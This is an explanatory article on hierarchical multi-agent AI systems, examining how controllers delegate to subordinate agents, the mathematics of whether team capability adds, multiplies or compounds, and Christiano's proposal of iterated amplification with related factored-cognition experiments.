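# AI systems that direct other AI systems, and whether their combined capability compounds

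## What controllers and subordinate AI systems are

A hierarchical multi-agent system, or team, is a group of AI systems in which one member, the controller, divides a task among the others, called subordinates, and combines their results. Different developers may call a controller an orchestrator, lead or planner, and a subordinate a subagent, worker or helper.

### From language model to agent

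Nearly all of these systems run on language models. A language model is a program that reads and writes text in units called tokens, which are usually short words or pieces of longer ones. To write an answer, the model computes which token is likely to come next, appends it, and repeats the calculation on the lengthened text. After training, the model by itself keeps nothing from one use to the next, so anything it is to take into account must be in the text it is given. The amount of text it can take in at once is its context window. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes a product with a context window of 200,000 tokens, or roughly 150,000 English words.

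A bare language model can only answer. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of the field, describe it as a stateless generator of responses, with no lasting memory and no way to observe or change anything outside its text. An agent is a language model together with software that supplies what is missing. The software offers the model tools, such as a web search or a program that runs code, and lets it use them in a loop. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop in three steps:

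$$a_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad o_t = E(a_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (a_t, o_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the history so far, which at the start contains only the task. The model $\pi$ reads the history and picks an action $a_t$, the environment $E$ returns an observation $o_t$, and the software appends both to the history (written $\oplus$). Suppose the first action is to search a collection of code for "pandas" and the search tool returns "Found 5 files". The software adds the query and the reply to the history, which the model reads before picking its second action. When the history outgrows the context window, the software shortens it, so an agent that works long enough can lose its own plan.

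A program that calls a language model several times may be a workflow rather than an agent in this sense. In Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024), Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang distinguish the two by who chooses the steps. A programmer fixes a workflow's steps in advance, in code, whereas the model chooses an agent's steps. (People use the word "agent" loosely, and Willison, in a blog post of the same title recommending the article, complained that most of them assume everyone shares their definition.) The distinction also applies to teams, since either a programmer or the controller can decide how to divide the work.

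### One delegated task, step by step

One of the test questions for Anthropic's research product was a request for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an American share index. The product's routine is a good model of the delegation cycle in general.

The controller reads the request, writes a plan, and saves it outside its context window in case the window overflows before the job ends. Then it splits the work among its subordinates. This request is easy to split because no company's board depends on another's, so each subordinate can take a batch of companies. Decomposition means splitting a task into pieces that agents can work on separately and whose results can be combined afterwards. Many tasks are much harder to decompose than this one.

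Next the controller writes the instructions. Each subordinate starts with a fresh history. In the simplest version of the cycle, that history contains only what the controller put there, so the subordinate has no access to any detail of the user's request that the controller left out. Anthropic found that each subordinate needs an objective, a format for its answer, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. Early versions of the controller wrote short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subordinate then researched the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

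The software now starts the subordinates, each with its own loop and its own context window. They search and read repeatedly, then send only a written report back to the controller. Suppose ten subordinates each read 150,000 tokens of web pages and return a report of 2,000 tokens. The team has read 1.5 million tokens, over seven times what fits in a single 200,000-token window, while the controller has read only 20,000 tokens of reports. But no member has seen all the material, and if a subordinate misreads a page, the controller receives the misreading without the original page. Kim and colleagues call this compression of shared knowledge into messages a "coordination tax". A team's coordination cost consists of this tax plus the time and computation needed to divide the work and merge the results.

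When the reports arrive, the controller checks them for gaps and conflicts. If a company is missing, it can start another subordinate or change the plan, and it repeats this cycle until it judges that it has enough information. It then assembles the answer. In Anthropic's product, another agent matches the claims in the finished text to sources. How good the check is depends heavily on the subject. A test suite can run a piece of software, and a proof checker can verify a formal proof line by line, but a controller reading a research report can often do little more than judge whether it looks right. A person can also do the checking.

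Another limitation was that the product's controller waited for a whole batch of subordinates to finish before it did anything else. In the meantime, it could not redirect them, they could not coordinate with each other, and one slow search could hold up the whole team.

### Who can send messages to whom

The star shape in that example, with a controller in the middle, is one of several arrangements. Kim and colleagues sort agent systems by which agents message each other, and identify five types: a single agent and four kinds of team. Qi and colleagues describe a further type, layered hierarchies.

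| Arrangement | Who messages whom | What a member has to go on | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody | The full history, up to the context limit | The agent |
| Independent agents | Each agent to a collector | Its own work | The collector merges the outputs |
| One controller | Controller to subordinates, and back | Its instructions and its own work; the controller has the reports | The controller checks and assembles |
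| Peers | Any agent to any other | Its own work and its peers' messages | Rounds of discussion that end in agreement |
| Mixture | Controller to subordinates, plus some peer messages | Instructions, its own work and some peers' findings | The controller, after peers have compared notes |
| Controllers under controllers | Each level to the levels next to it | Instructions from above, reports from below | The top controller |

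Independent agents are the simplest team to build and the least protected against errors. In the version that Kim and colleagues tested, the collector joined the agents' outputs end to end without comparing them or taking a vote, so any agent's mistake went into the result. A collector can instead compare answers from several agents that attempt the same job. Anthropic calls this voting and distinguishes it from sectioning, where agents take different parts of a job. Voting helps to the extent that the agents make different mistakes. Agents that share a model and a set of instructions may well all make the same mistake, which a vote cannot remove.

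Peers avoid dependence on a single controller, but the number of possible conversations grows faster than the number of agents. Among $n$ agents there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which is 45 for ten agents and 4,950 for a hundred, while a controller with a hundred subordinates has a hundred links. A leader may also emerge among peers. *Agents in Games* (2026), by the start-up investor Y Combinator, describes the firm's experiment in which 50 agents spent three hours in the video game Minecraft with the goal "Build a thriving civilization." They had a directory of agents and a shared workspace, and could message each other directly. Nobody appointed a leader, but the agent listed first in the directory became one. Others asked it for approvals, and it wrote the colony's plan. The 50 agents sent about 5,900 messages, roughly 118 each, and spent much of the run in crowded shelters rationing food.

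This mixture is common in current products. *Agent team* (Rijo, 2026) defines an agent team as a group that claims tasks from a shared list and exchanges messages directly, usually under a lead. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*, a feature of its programming tool Antigravity, is similar. Named agents split a task, coordinate on a shared message board, and have a verifier to check their work. A shared list or board lets a subordinate see what others are doing without the controller having to pass it on.

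Adding layers of controllers lets a team grow beyond the number of subordinates whose reports one controller can read. If every controller directs ten others, three levels of delegation put 1,000 workers at the bottom with 111 controllers above them. Findings may then be summarized three times before they reach the top, and each summary may omit something important. The terminology is not settled. Qi and colleagues classify layered hierarchies as "hybrid", a word that Kim and colleagues use for a controller whose subordinates can also message each other.

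### From the contract net to present-day products

Delegation among programs is much older than language models. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a scheme for networks of processors, or nodes, none of which has enough information to solve the whole problem. A node with a task to hand out becomes that task's manager and announces the kind of task, which nodes may bid, what a bid should contain and when bidding closes. Idle nodes rank the announcements and bid for one that suits them. The manager compares the bids, awards a contract and later receives a report.

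Smith's worked example comes from a simulated network for mapping vehicle traffic. Node 25, the manager, has processing power but no sensors, so it announces a job for sensor nodes in its area. Node 42 bids with its position and a list of three sensors, and node 25 awards it a contract to supply data from two of them. The manager picks contractors that cover the area with a good variety of sensors. Sensor nodes also choose between managers, picking the nearest one to keep communication easy.

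Manager and contractor are roles, and a node can hold both at once. A contractor that divides its task and awards the pieces to others becomes the manager of those new contracts, so layers of controllers form without anyone designing a hierarchy. Smith distributed work to gain speed and reliability, to make adding nodes easier, and to suit problems that are spread over a physical area. If a contractor broke down, for instance, its manager could detect the failure and announce the task again. Smith thought the scheme best suited to problems that break into fairly independent subtasks, each large enough that handing it out takes less time than it saves. Both conditions also apply to teams of language models.

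The contract net had no general way to describe a task. The protocol fixed the slots in a message, but a person had to work out what went into them for each new kind of problem. Language models removed much of that work. In *HuggingGPT*, Shen, Song and colleagues (2023) gave the manager's role to ChatGPT and let it work from descriptions in ordinary English. They treated this controller as a system that could handle only text. Its subordinates were specialist models from Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, and could do things like detect objects in a picture or read text aloud.

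HuggingGPT works in four stages. The controller first turns the request into a numbered list of tasks, giving each task's inputs and the tasks it depends on. It then picks a specialist model for each task. The full library is far too big for the context window, so the software lists only the most downloaded models of the right type. The specialists then run, in parallel where no task needs another's output, and finally the controller writes an answer from the results. One user asked for a new image that copied the pose of a person in a photograph, plus a spoken description of it. The controller split this into six tasks and correctly put pose detection before image generation. Neither the controller, which is a text model, nor any single specialist could have handled the request alone.

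The controllers often planned poorly. On 46 requests for which human experts had written the correct plan, GPT-4 got 41% of the step-by-step plans and 58% of the branching ones right, while GPT-3.5 got 18% and 21%. The choice of controller also greatly affected the results. Human judges reviewed 130 requests and found that the system resolved 63% of them with GPT-3.5 as controller, 16% with Vicuna-13b and 7% with Alpaca-13b, both smaller open models. All three controllers used the same library, so the specialist models were far more useful under a good controller. Planning explains only part of the gap. The judges accepted 79% of Vicuna-13b's plans, so most of its failures came later, in choosing models or writing up the results.

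HuggingGPT made its plan before any specialist ran, and its four stages followed a fixed order. In products from 2025 and 2026, the controller starts subordinates as often as it needs to and can revise the plan after reading their reports. Many subordinates are now full agents with their own loops, whereas HuggingGPT's specialists mostly took one input and returned one output. Teams have grown as large as the thousand-agent swarms that Y Combinator credits with solving hundreds of open mathematical problems. But in October 2026, Anthropic's *Building agents* advised developers on when to use fewer subordinates and how to move their work back into the main agent's loop.

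### Why build a team at all

The most obvious reason is time, since ten searches run at once finish sooner than ten in a row if none depends on another's result. For long tasks, separate context windows are probably more important, because they let a team work through more material than any one member could hold, as in the example of the ten readers.

Specialisation can mean different models, as in HuggingGPT, or one model with different instructions and tools. The second kind can help even though every member has the same underlying ability. A single agent with many duties has to fit all of them into one set of instructions, and Qi and colleagues point out that the duties can then conflict. Anthropic's example is a system that answers users and also screens their requests for inappropriate content. Two copies of a model, one for each duty, tend to do better than one copy with both.

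A controller can also save money by sending the easy pieces of a task to a small, cheap model and keeping the expensive one for the hard pieces. A second agent can check the first one's work without having made the same choices, though the check is less independent than it looks if both run on the same model.

A single agent, however, has its whole history in one place and doesn't have to coordinate with others. Anthropic advised against teams for work in which all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, and at the time considered most programming a poor fit. By the company's figures, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system about fifteen times as many. So when a team beats a single agent, the reason may simply be that it used more computation. Testing this requires an equal-budget comparison, in which both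 may use the same amount of computation or money.

It is still uncertain how much a team of AI systems can do that its members could not do alone on the same budget, and how their abilities combine. The abilities may simply add up, each member may contribute more when the others are more capable, or what the team produces in one round may make it more capable in the next.

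## What it means for capability to add, multiply or compound

Suppose a controller writes a plan and a subordinate carries it out, and the job succeeds only if both do well. Let $c$ be the chance of a good plan and $w$ the chance that the subordinate executes a good plan correctly. The team then succeeds with chance $c \times w$, which is 25% if both are 0.5. Raising either chance to 0.8 increases this to 40%, a gain of 15 points. Raising both increases it to 64%, a gain of 39 points, which is 9 more than the sum of the separate gains. The extra 9 points arise because better execution helps more when good plans are more likely.

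### Three different claims

Abilities add when each member's contribution is worth the same whatever the others can do. If ten agents each look up 20 different companies, they cover 200, and replacing one with an agent that covers 30 adds ten, however many the others cover. Abilities multiply when more capable teammates make each member's contribution worth more, as with the planner and the worker. They compound when what a team produces in one round makes the team more capable in the next.

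When capabilities multiply, a weakness in one part also limits the whole system. If a controller's plans are good only 20% of the time, the system can succeed at most 20% of the time, even if the models it directs are perfect. Similarly, five stages that each work 90% of the time will all succeed only 59% of the time. HuggingGPT fits this pattern, since its specialist models were far less useful under a weak controller than under a strong one.

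Members can also make each other partly redundant. Suppose two agents attempt the same job and only one needs to succeed. If each has a 0.5 chance, they succeed 75% of the time. Raising one agent's chance to 0.8 increases this to 90%, and raising both increases it to 96%. The two upgrades together therefore add 21 points, compared with 39 when a planner and a worker must both succeed. An experimenter can tell which case applies by testing all four combinations of weak and strong members.

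Compounding describes how capability grows over time. A team that gains 10% of its current capability in every round is 2.6 times as capable after ten rounds, while one that gains a fixed tenth of its starting capability is only twice as capable. A team can multiply its members' capability without compounding it if they start each job with no memory of earlier ones. Even a single agent might compound its capability by keeping useful notes.

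A team can inherit earlier results and still fail to use them. In *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), Cao, Mao and colleagues had a supervisor agent repeatedly replace a team that was writing a kernel, a small program for a graphics processor. Each new team inherited the earlier teams' files. The fourth team recommended a promising technique in its own report but not in the shared notes, and the next three teams ignored it. The supervisor then created a role for merging old findings, after which the eighth team got the technique to work and the ninth built it into the kernel. Later work clearly built on earlier work here. To show that the gains compounded, the study would have to compare these teams with teams that had no access to the notes, and find that the gap between the two groups widened from round to round.

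### Choosing the yardstick

Whether abilities add or multiply depends partly on the scale. The planner's and worker's chances of success, $c$ and $w$, multiply, but their logarithms add, since $\log(cw) = \log c + \log w$. The choice of what to measure can matter even more than the scale.

Take the length of task that an agent can complete. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) relates it to accuracy on single steps. If an agent gets each step right with chance $p$, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with success rate $s$ is

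$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

At a success rate of one half, raising per-step accuracy from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the task length from 69 steps to 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point on single steps is therefore a tenfold gain when measured by task length.

The length of task an agent can complete also depends on how reliable the agent has to be. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, discussed tests in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model in the data, completed half of the tasks that took a person 59 minutes and 80% of those that took 15 minutes.

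Agents that work in parallel often finish sooner but cost more, because they spend tokens on coordination. A team of weak models may still be more cost-effective than a single strong one. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that teams built on a small open model beat agents running the much stronger GPT-5.6-sol on four of eight tasks for the same money.

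The most demanding test is whether a team can do a task that no member can do alone, but the result means little unless we know how many attempts each was allowed. An agent that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average will probably look incapable after ten attempts, yet it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand. A team that solves the problem may therefore have made more attempts than any member did alone.

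### Why the budgets should match, and when they should not

Comparing arrangements of agents on equal budgets separates the effect of organisation from the effect of a larger budget. Kim and colleagues capped the total number of turns, so each team member got fewer turns than an agent working alone, and gave every arrangement the same prompts and tools.

There is a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to do well in such a test. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, write $Y$ for the correct answer, $C$ for everything a single agent can read and $M$ for the messages that team members write from it. Because the messages come from $C$, they cannot carry more information about the answer than $C$ does:

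$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

A single agent could always write itself the same messages that a team's agents send each other, and answer from those. Tran and Kiela found that on questions that required chaining several facts, one agent matched or beat the teams at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning.

But the inequality is about how much information is available, and a model may use that information badly. It also assumes that all the relevant information fits into one agent's context. Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up when a context is so long or noisy that a single agent misses what matters.

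An equal-budget comparison is the wrong test when a single agent cannot use the extra budget to improve its work. On one machine-learning task, Wang and colleagues doubled an agent's session from 6 to 12 hours, and its average score rose only from 52.0 to 52.7 out of 100. Two agents working together for 6 hours, which is the same total agent time, raised the average by 5.4 points. In the kernel experiment by Cao and colleagues, a single agent's program levelled off at 0.51 times the speed of an expert's. Their changing team reached 0.74 with the same number of tokens and 1.21 with more, taking the best of two runs in each case. Testing only the smaller budget would have missed most of the team's gain over the single agent. Testing several budgets is more informative, as long as the single agent can use each one as well as possible, which may mean starting over many times.

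### Repeated attempts

The simplest team is a set of agents that attempt the same problem separately. If each succeeds with chance $p$, then all $k$ of them fail with chance $(1-p)^k$, and at least one succeeds with chance

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

For $p = 0.1$ and $k = 10$, the formula gives 65%. It assumes that attempts are independent and that $p$ is the same for every problem. Suppose instead that $p$ is 0.2 on half the problems and zero on the rest. The average is still 0.1, but ten attempts solve only about 45% of the problems, and no number of attempts will solve more than half.

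*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that such variation always lowers the result for a given average, so the simple formula gives an upper bound. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in data on 128 mathematics problems. Success on each problem followed the formula, but the average rose much more slowly because a few very hard problems remained unsolved after many attempts.

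Some tasks have a score instead of a pass or fail. When the scores of single attempts follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, Wang and colleagues write the expected best of $N$ attempts as $\mu + \sigma a_N$. The factor $a_N$ is about 1.5 for ten attempts and 2.5 for a hundred, so the last ninety attempts raise the expected best score by only about one standard deviation. As a rough rule, ten teams of ten will therefore beat a hundred separate agents if working together raises the average score by more than that, assuming team scores have the same spread as individual scores.

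Repeated attempts are useful only if a checker can recognise the right answer. Suppose each attempt has a probability $p = 0.1$ of being right, and the checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. Then $0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.05)$, or 69%, of accepted answers are right, and more attempts do not change that share. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examines this problem in programs that passed incomplete test suites. Weaker models wrote more faulty programs that passed. For the 2024 models tested, the best number of attempts was often below ten when a faulty program carried a penalty. A sound checker for formal proofs avoids this problem because it never accepts an invalid proof.

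### Correlated errors

A team without a reliable checker can vote, but the vote can be less accurate than the team's best model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% of them the vote was wrong even though some model had the right answer.

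The cause was correlated errors, mistakes that several agents make together. Different models make them too, not just copies of one model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected from random choice. The overlap was larger between models from the same company and between more accurate models, so more accurate models may be less useful as checks on each other.

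If a team returns one of its members' answers, and all the members fail together on a fraction $\beta$ of questions, then no vote or method of picking the best model for each question can be right more than $1-\beta$ of the time. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured this fraction for 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All of them failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, so the limit was 94.8%. Estimates based on how often pairs of models failed together predicted a joint failure rate of only about 2%, so testing models in pairs can understate how often a large team will fail together.

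This ceiling does not apply to a team that splits a problem into parts and combines the partial results into a new answer. Such a team can, in principle, solve problems that no member solves alone.

### Chains of steps

A good but imperfect checker can give a long task a reasonable chance of success when it would otherwise almost certainly fail. If a task needs $N$ steps and each succeeds independently with probability $p$, the whole chain succeeds with probability $p^N$. With $p = 0.99$ and 100 steps, that is about 37%. If a checker catches nine errors in ten and has the faulty steps redone, the error rate per step falls from 1% to about 0.1%, and the chain succeeds about 90% of the time. Over 1,000 steps, the same checker raises the chance of success from roughly 0.004% to 36%.

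These figures assume that every step is necessary and equally hard, that a second try is as reliable as the first, and that the checker is equally likely to catch any error. Correlated errors can make the last two assumptions false, for instance when the checker and the worker run on the same model.

Ord originally found that a constant failure rate fitted the data on task length fairly well. If the failure rate is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes a day's work half the time would complete two days' work a quarter of the time. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted a newer analysis in which the failure rate falls during a task.

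*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success rates at different task lengths cannot establish whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task. If some tasks are harder than others, the hard ones tend to fail early and the easier ones remain, so the failure rate seems to fall even if it is constant within every task. Repeated runs of the same task help to separate these explanations, as do results at a fixed point inside tasks of different lengths. In Zhao's experiments, asking two models for twice as many steps made them less accurate on the first steps, which the short and long versions of the task shared, and this suggests that a step is harder when it is part of a longer task.

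Earlier mistakes can also cause later ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites results for an older programming agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, calls the assumption of independent errors a useful null model, not a confirmed law. If mistakes in an agent's history contribute to later ones, giving each subordinate a fresh history could help in ways the simple formula doesn't include.

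### Work that cannot be split

Amdahl's law, from the study of parallel computers, limits how much faster a team can finish a fixed job. If a fraction $f$ of the work can run in parallel and the rest must run in sequence, $N$ agents give a speed-up of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/N}$$

If 10% of the work is strictly serial, ten agents finish 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred finish 9.2 times as fast, and a thousand finish 9.9 times as fast. No number of agents could finish more than ten times as fast. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that some problems are serial by nature, such as simulating a system in which each state depends on the one before.

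The law assumes that the parallel work divides evenly and that coordination adds no overhead. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, using teams of up to five agents with 20 programming subtasks each. They assigned the subtasks in advance to minimize coordination and varied how many depended on earlier ones. Jobs with more independent subtasks gained more from extra agents, as the law predicts, and the mostly serial jobs gained almost nothing. Even on the most parallel jobs, teams running GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell well short of the law's limit, while those running Claude Sonnet 4.6 were not significantly below it.

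Duplicated effort accounts for part of such a shortfall. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026) note in *SquidAgent* that parallel teams often run slower than one agent because subordinates have to reconstruct context the controller already has. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) represents these losses by multiplying $N$ by an efficiency $E$ below one. At $E = 0.5$, the speed-up from ten agents drops from 5.3 to 3.6, but the speed-up from a thousand barely changes because, with that many agents, serial work takes up nearly all the time.

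The limit is much less severe if the job can grow with the team. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites Gustafson's law, which assumes that extra processors are used to do more work in the same time. If a thousand agents spend 10% of a run waiting for serial work and the other 90% on separate pieces, one agent would need about 900 times as long to do the same work. A thousand agents may therefore be much more useful for attempting a thousand proofs than for speeding up one.

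### Messages and links

Amdahl's law leaves out communication overhead. If 1,000 AI systems all communicate with one another, they need 499,500 links, while a controller with 999 subordinates needs only 999. But the controller has to handle all 999 itself. If each report is 2,000 tokens long, the reports total about two million tokens, ten times a 200,000-token context window. Each system in the fully connected group has this load too, since it also has 999 others to keep up with.

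A simple model shows how adding agents can slow a team down. Suppose 1,000 hours of work divide perfectly, and the controller then spends one minute on each subordinate's report. In minutes, the total time with $N$ subordinates is

$$T = \frac{60{,}000}{N} + N$$

A hundred subordinates finish in just under 12 hours, and 245 finish in about 8, the shortest time for any team size. A thousand take almost 18 hours and spend nearly all of it waiting for the controller. Under Amdahl's law, by contrast, adding an agent never makes the team slower.

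The model assumes that the controller handles reports one at a time and that their length stays the same as the team grows. Layers of controllers, shorter reports or a shared message board can change that. The number of links is also only a rough guide to overhead, because agents use some links more than others. In the teams that Kim and colleagues tested, overhead relative to a single agent was 263% for peers, 285% with one controller, and 515% when subordinates could message both the controller and each other.

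Several of these limits can apply to the same team, so finding the one that matters means changing one thing at a time.

| Model | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Agents that never communicate solve more problems as their number grows, and repeated runs on any one problem follow $1-(1-p)^k$ |
| Chain | With the team size fixed, success falls as the task gets longer, and a better checker helps most on the longest tasks |
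| Amdahl's law | Completion time levels off as agents join, and falls again only when the serial part gets shorter |
| Communication | Completion time starts to rise as agents join, and falls when they send fewer or shorter messages |

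## The proposal to build a strong reasoner from a tree of weaker ones

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a hierarchy in which the controller and all its subordinates are the same reasoner. A person answers a question and can consult a machine, which answers any question exactly as that person would if they could consult the machine too. In effect the person is asking copies of themselves, who can ask further copies, and so on. Christiano called this HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH".

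HCH is an idealisation, since no machine imitates a person perfectly and the tree of copies never ends. A finite version is easier to picture. Suppose every reasoner who delegates asks five sub-questions, and there are four levels of delegation. The number of reasoners is then

$$1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781$$

The 625 reasoners at the bottom answer their questions directly, while the other 156 write sub-questions and combine the answers. If each works for ten minutes, the tree puts 130 hours of thought into the question. But none of them sees the whole problem. The reasoner at the top knows the original question but has only five short answers to work from, and a reasoner at the bottom may be estimating the cost of a bus depot without knowing what the estimate is for.

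Christiano wanted a way to train AI systems on tasks that people can neither demonstrate nor judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. A model trained on people's opinions would learn their mistakes, and waiting to see how real systems turn out would take ten years. A person who could delegate questions about costs, likely usage and risks might judge the designs better than anyone could unaided.

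### Training a model to imitate the tree

Every extra level of delegation means the tree takes about five times as much computation to run. Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification, a training method meant to avoid this growth. A person answers questions with the help of several copies of the current model, and the developers then train the model to give the same answers by itself. Copies of the improved model help the person in the next round.

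The model starts out answering at random, so in the first round the person gets no useful help and the model learns to answer like one unaided person. If the model learns to imitate each group perfectly, the second round teaches it to imitate a group of six, because the person now has five copies of it as helpers. In the next three rounds, it learns to imitate trees of 31, 156 and 781 people. After five rounds, a single model would imitate the whole tree, although answering a training question never took more than one person and five copies of the model.

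The tree and the training loop rest on separate claims. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ for a person answering questions with access to a model $M$, and defines the loop as repeatedly training $M$ to imitate $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$. The tree rests on the claim that combining members makes $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ more capable than $M$. The loop also requires this gain to compound, which means the trained model has to keep the gain and then make the next team better too.

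Christiano and colleagues pointed out that the teamwork doesn't have to be efficient. If ten agents together do only 10% better than one, the model can still learn from them. The total gain depends on how much capability is lost when the model imitates the team. With a 10% gain in every round and no loss, a model would be 6.7 times as capable after 20 rounds. If imitation loses 5% each time, the figure drops to 2.4, and if it loses 9%, there is almost no progress.

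The experiments used five artificial tasks, with a hand-written program in place of the person. In one task, the model received a rule that sends each of 64 items to another item, and had to find where an item ends up after the rule is applied many times. The program splits a question about 40 steps into two smaller ones, first where the item is after 20 steps, and then where the resulting item is after 20 more. Repeated splitting eventually leaves single steps, which the program can look up. Another task was to find the shortest route between two points in a network.

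The trained model learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while iterated amplification needed 6,000 to 24,000 queries to the program per task. It needed so few queries because a second model learned to imitate how the program split questions and then produced the training data.

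The gains built on each other. Once the model could handle short chains of steps, the team could handle chains about twice as long, which the model then learned to handle itself. The model was always slightly less accurate than the team it was imitating, and the team was slightly less accurate on longer chains than the model was on the shorter chains the team relied on. The experiments used problems of at most 64 items, so they could not show how far the process would continue.

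The experiments also assumed a reliable tree, using a program that always split questions correctly and got the right answer whenever it looked up a basic fact. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the results gave no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. The method also has no outside check on its answers. AlphaZero, a game-playing program that improved by a similar loop, always had access to the game's result. In iterated amplification, if a person's way of splitting questions leads to a wrong answer, the model learns that answer.

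### Four premises

The argument that a tree of reasoners can do more than any of its members rests on four premises:

1. Hard questions decompose into easier ones that someone can answer without knowing the rest.
2. After enough splitting, every piece is within a member's reach.
3. A member can assemble the answers without redoing the work behind them.
4. Errors do not accumulate on the way up.

Christiano and colleagues supported the argument by pointing to human organisations, which often achieve much more than individuals. They expected copies of a model to be easier to coordinate than people, since copies have no conflicting interests. The copies can also work one after another, so the task does not have to be one that can be done in parallel.

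### Splitting hard questions

Some insights seem to require one mind to hold several facts at once. A doctor may recognise a rare disease from a rash, a recent trip abroad and an odd blood test. If three specialists each look at only one of these, each may correctly report that it is harmless on its own. The controller could ask whether any of the findings are connected, but 50 findings contain 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and somebody still has to know enough to recognise the right group. Knowledge that takes years to acquire poses a similar problem, because a reasoner who has ten minutes and has never studied calculus can't answer a sub-question that needs it.

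Christiano and colleagues accepted that splitting a problem can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. But the trained model doesn't have to use the tree's method. It learns only from the tree's answers and may find its own shortcuts, including ones that treat the problem as a whole. These shortcuts could make up for the inefficiency of splitting, but they don't help when a problem needs an insight the tree never reaches, because then the model has no right answer to imitate.

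Some evidence comes from an experiment with people, which Goldhaber and Evans (2020) report in *Solving math problems by relay*. It tested factored cognition, the idea that people or machines can solve complex problems by splitting them into self-contained pieces. They recruited 103 programmers to work on 40 mathematical programming problems, each of which would take one person 20 to 90 minutes. A player worked on a problem for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone new. The players solved four problems in a total of 48 hours of work, which is enough time for one person to solve 32 problems at 90 minutes each.

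The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because of a single faulty line of code that no player found in their ten-minute turn. One participant recalled sometimes opening a ten-page document and spending the whole turn reading it. Players made progress more easily when someone before them had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

This is only weak evidence against the tree. The players were new to the format, few of them worked on each problem, and Goldhaber and Evans did not rigorously compare them with people working alone. The players also worked in a chain and could see the whole problem, whereas members of a tree get separate questions. A language model can read ten pages in seconds, so it would need much less time to catch up.

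Giving a model less to read can even be an advantage. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on the same worked solutions in two ways. One model could read the whole solution so far, while the other could read only the current sub-problem and passed back its answer. On problems like those in training, the full-view model matched the other once it had enough data. On solutions only modestly longer than those in training, its accuracy collapsed, while the other model stayed accurate on much longer ones. The full-view model could learn false shortcuts, such as copying an earlier number that happened to equal the final answer in the training problems. But the solutions came already split into sub-problems, so the models did not have to find a good way to divide them.

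### Putting the answers back together

Ought, a research organisation that studied factored cognition, tested whether people can judge an argument when each of them sees only one step (Ought, 2020). An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with sub-claims, and each sub-claim with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that pointed the other way. Each judge saw either the main claim with its sub-claims, or one sub-claim with its quotations. The whole tree of claims passed only if every step seemed likely to be valid.

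The analysis covered 49 trees and 2,722 judgments. With the settings chosen to avoid accepting false claims, the judges accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. People who saw only the main claim could do no better than chance, so the arguments helped. But Ought chose these settings after seeing the data, and with other settings only 60% of the accepted claims were true. The judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

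Some errors came from missing context. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The rest of the review made clear that they were adults, but that evidence was spread over several passages and hard to fit into a short quotation.

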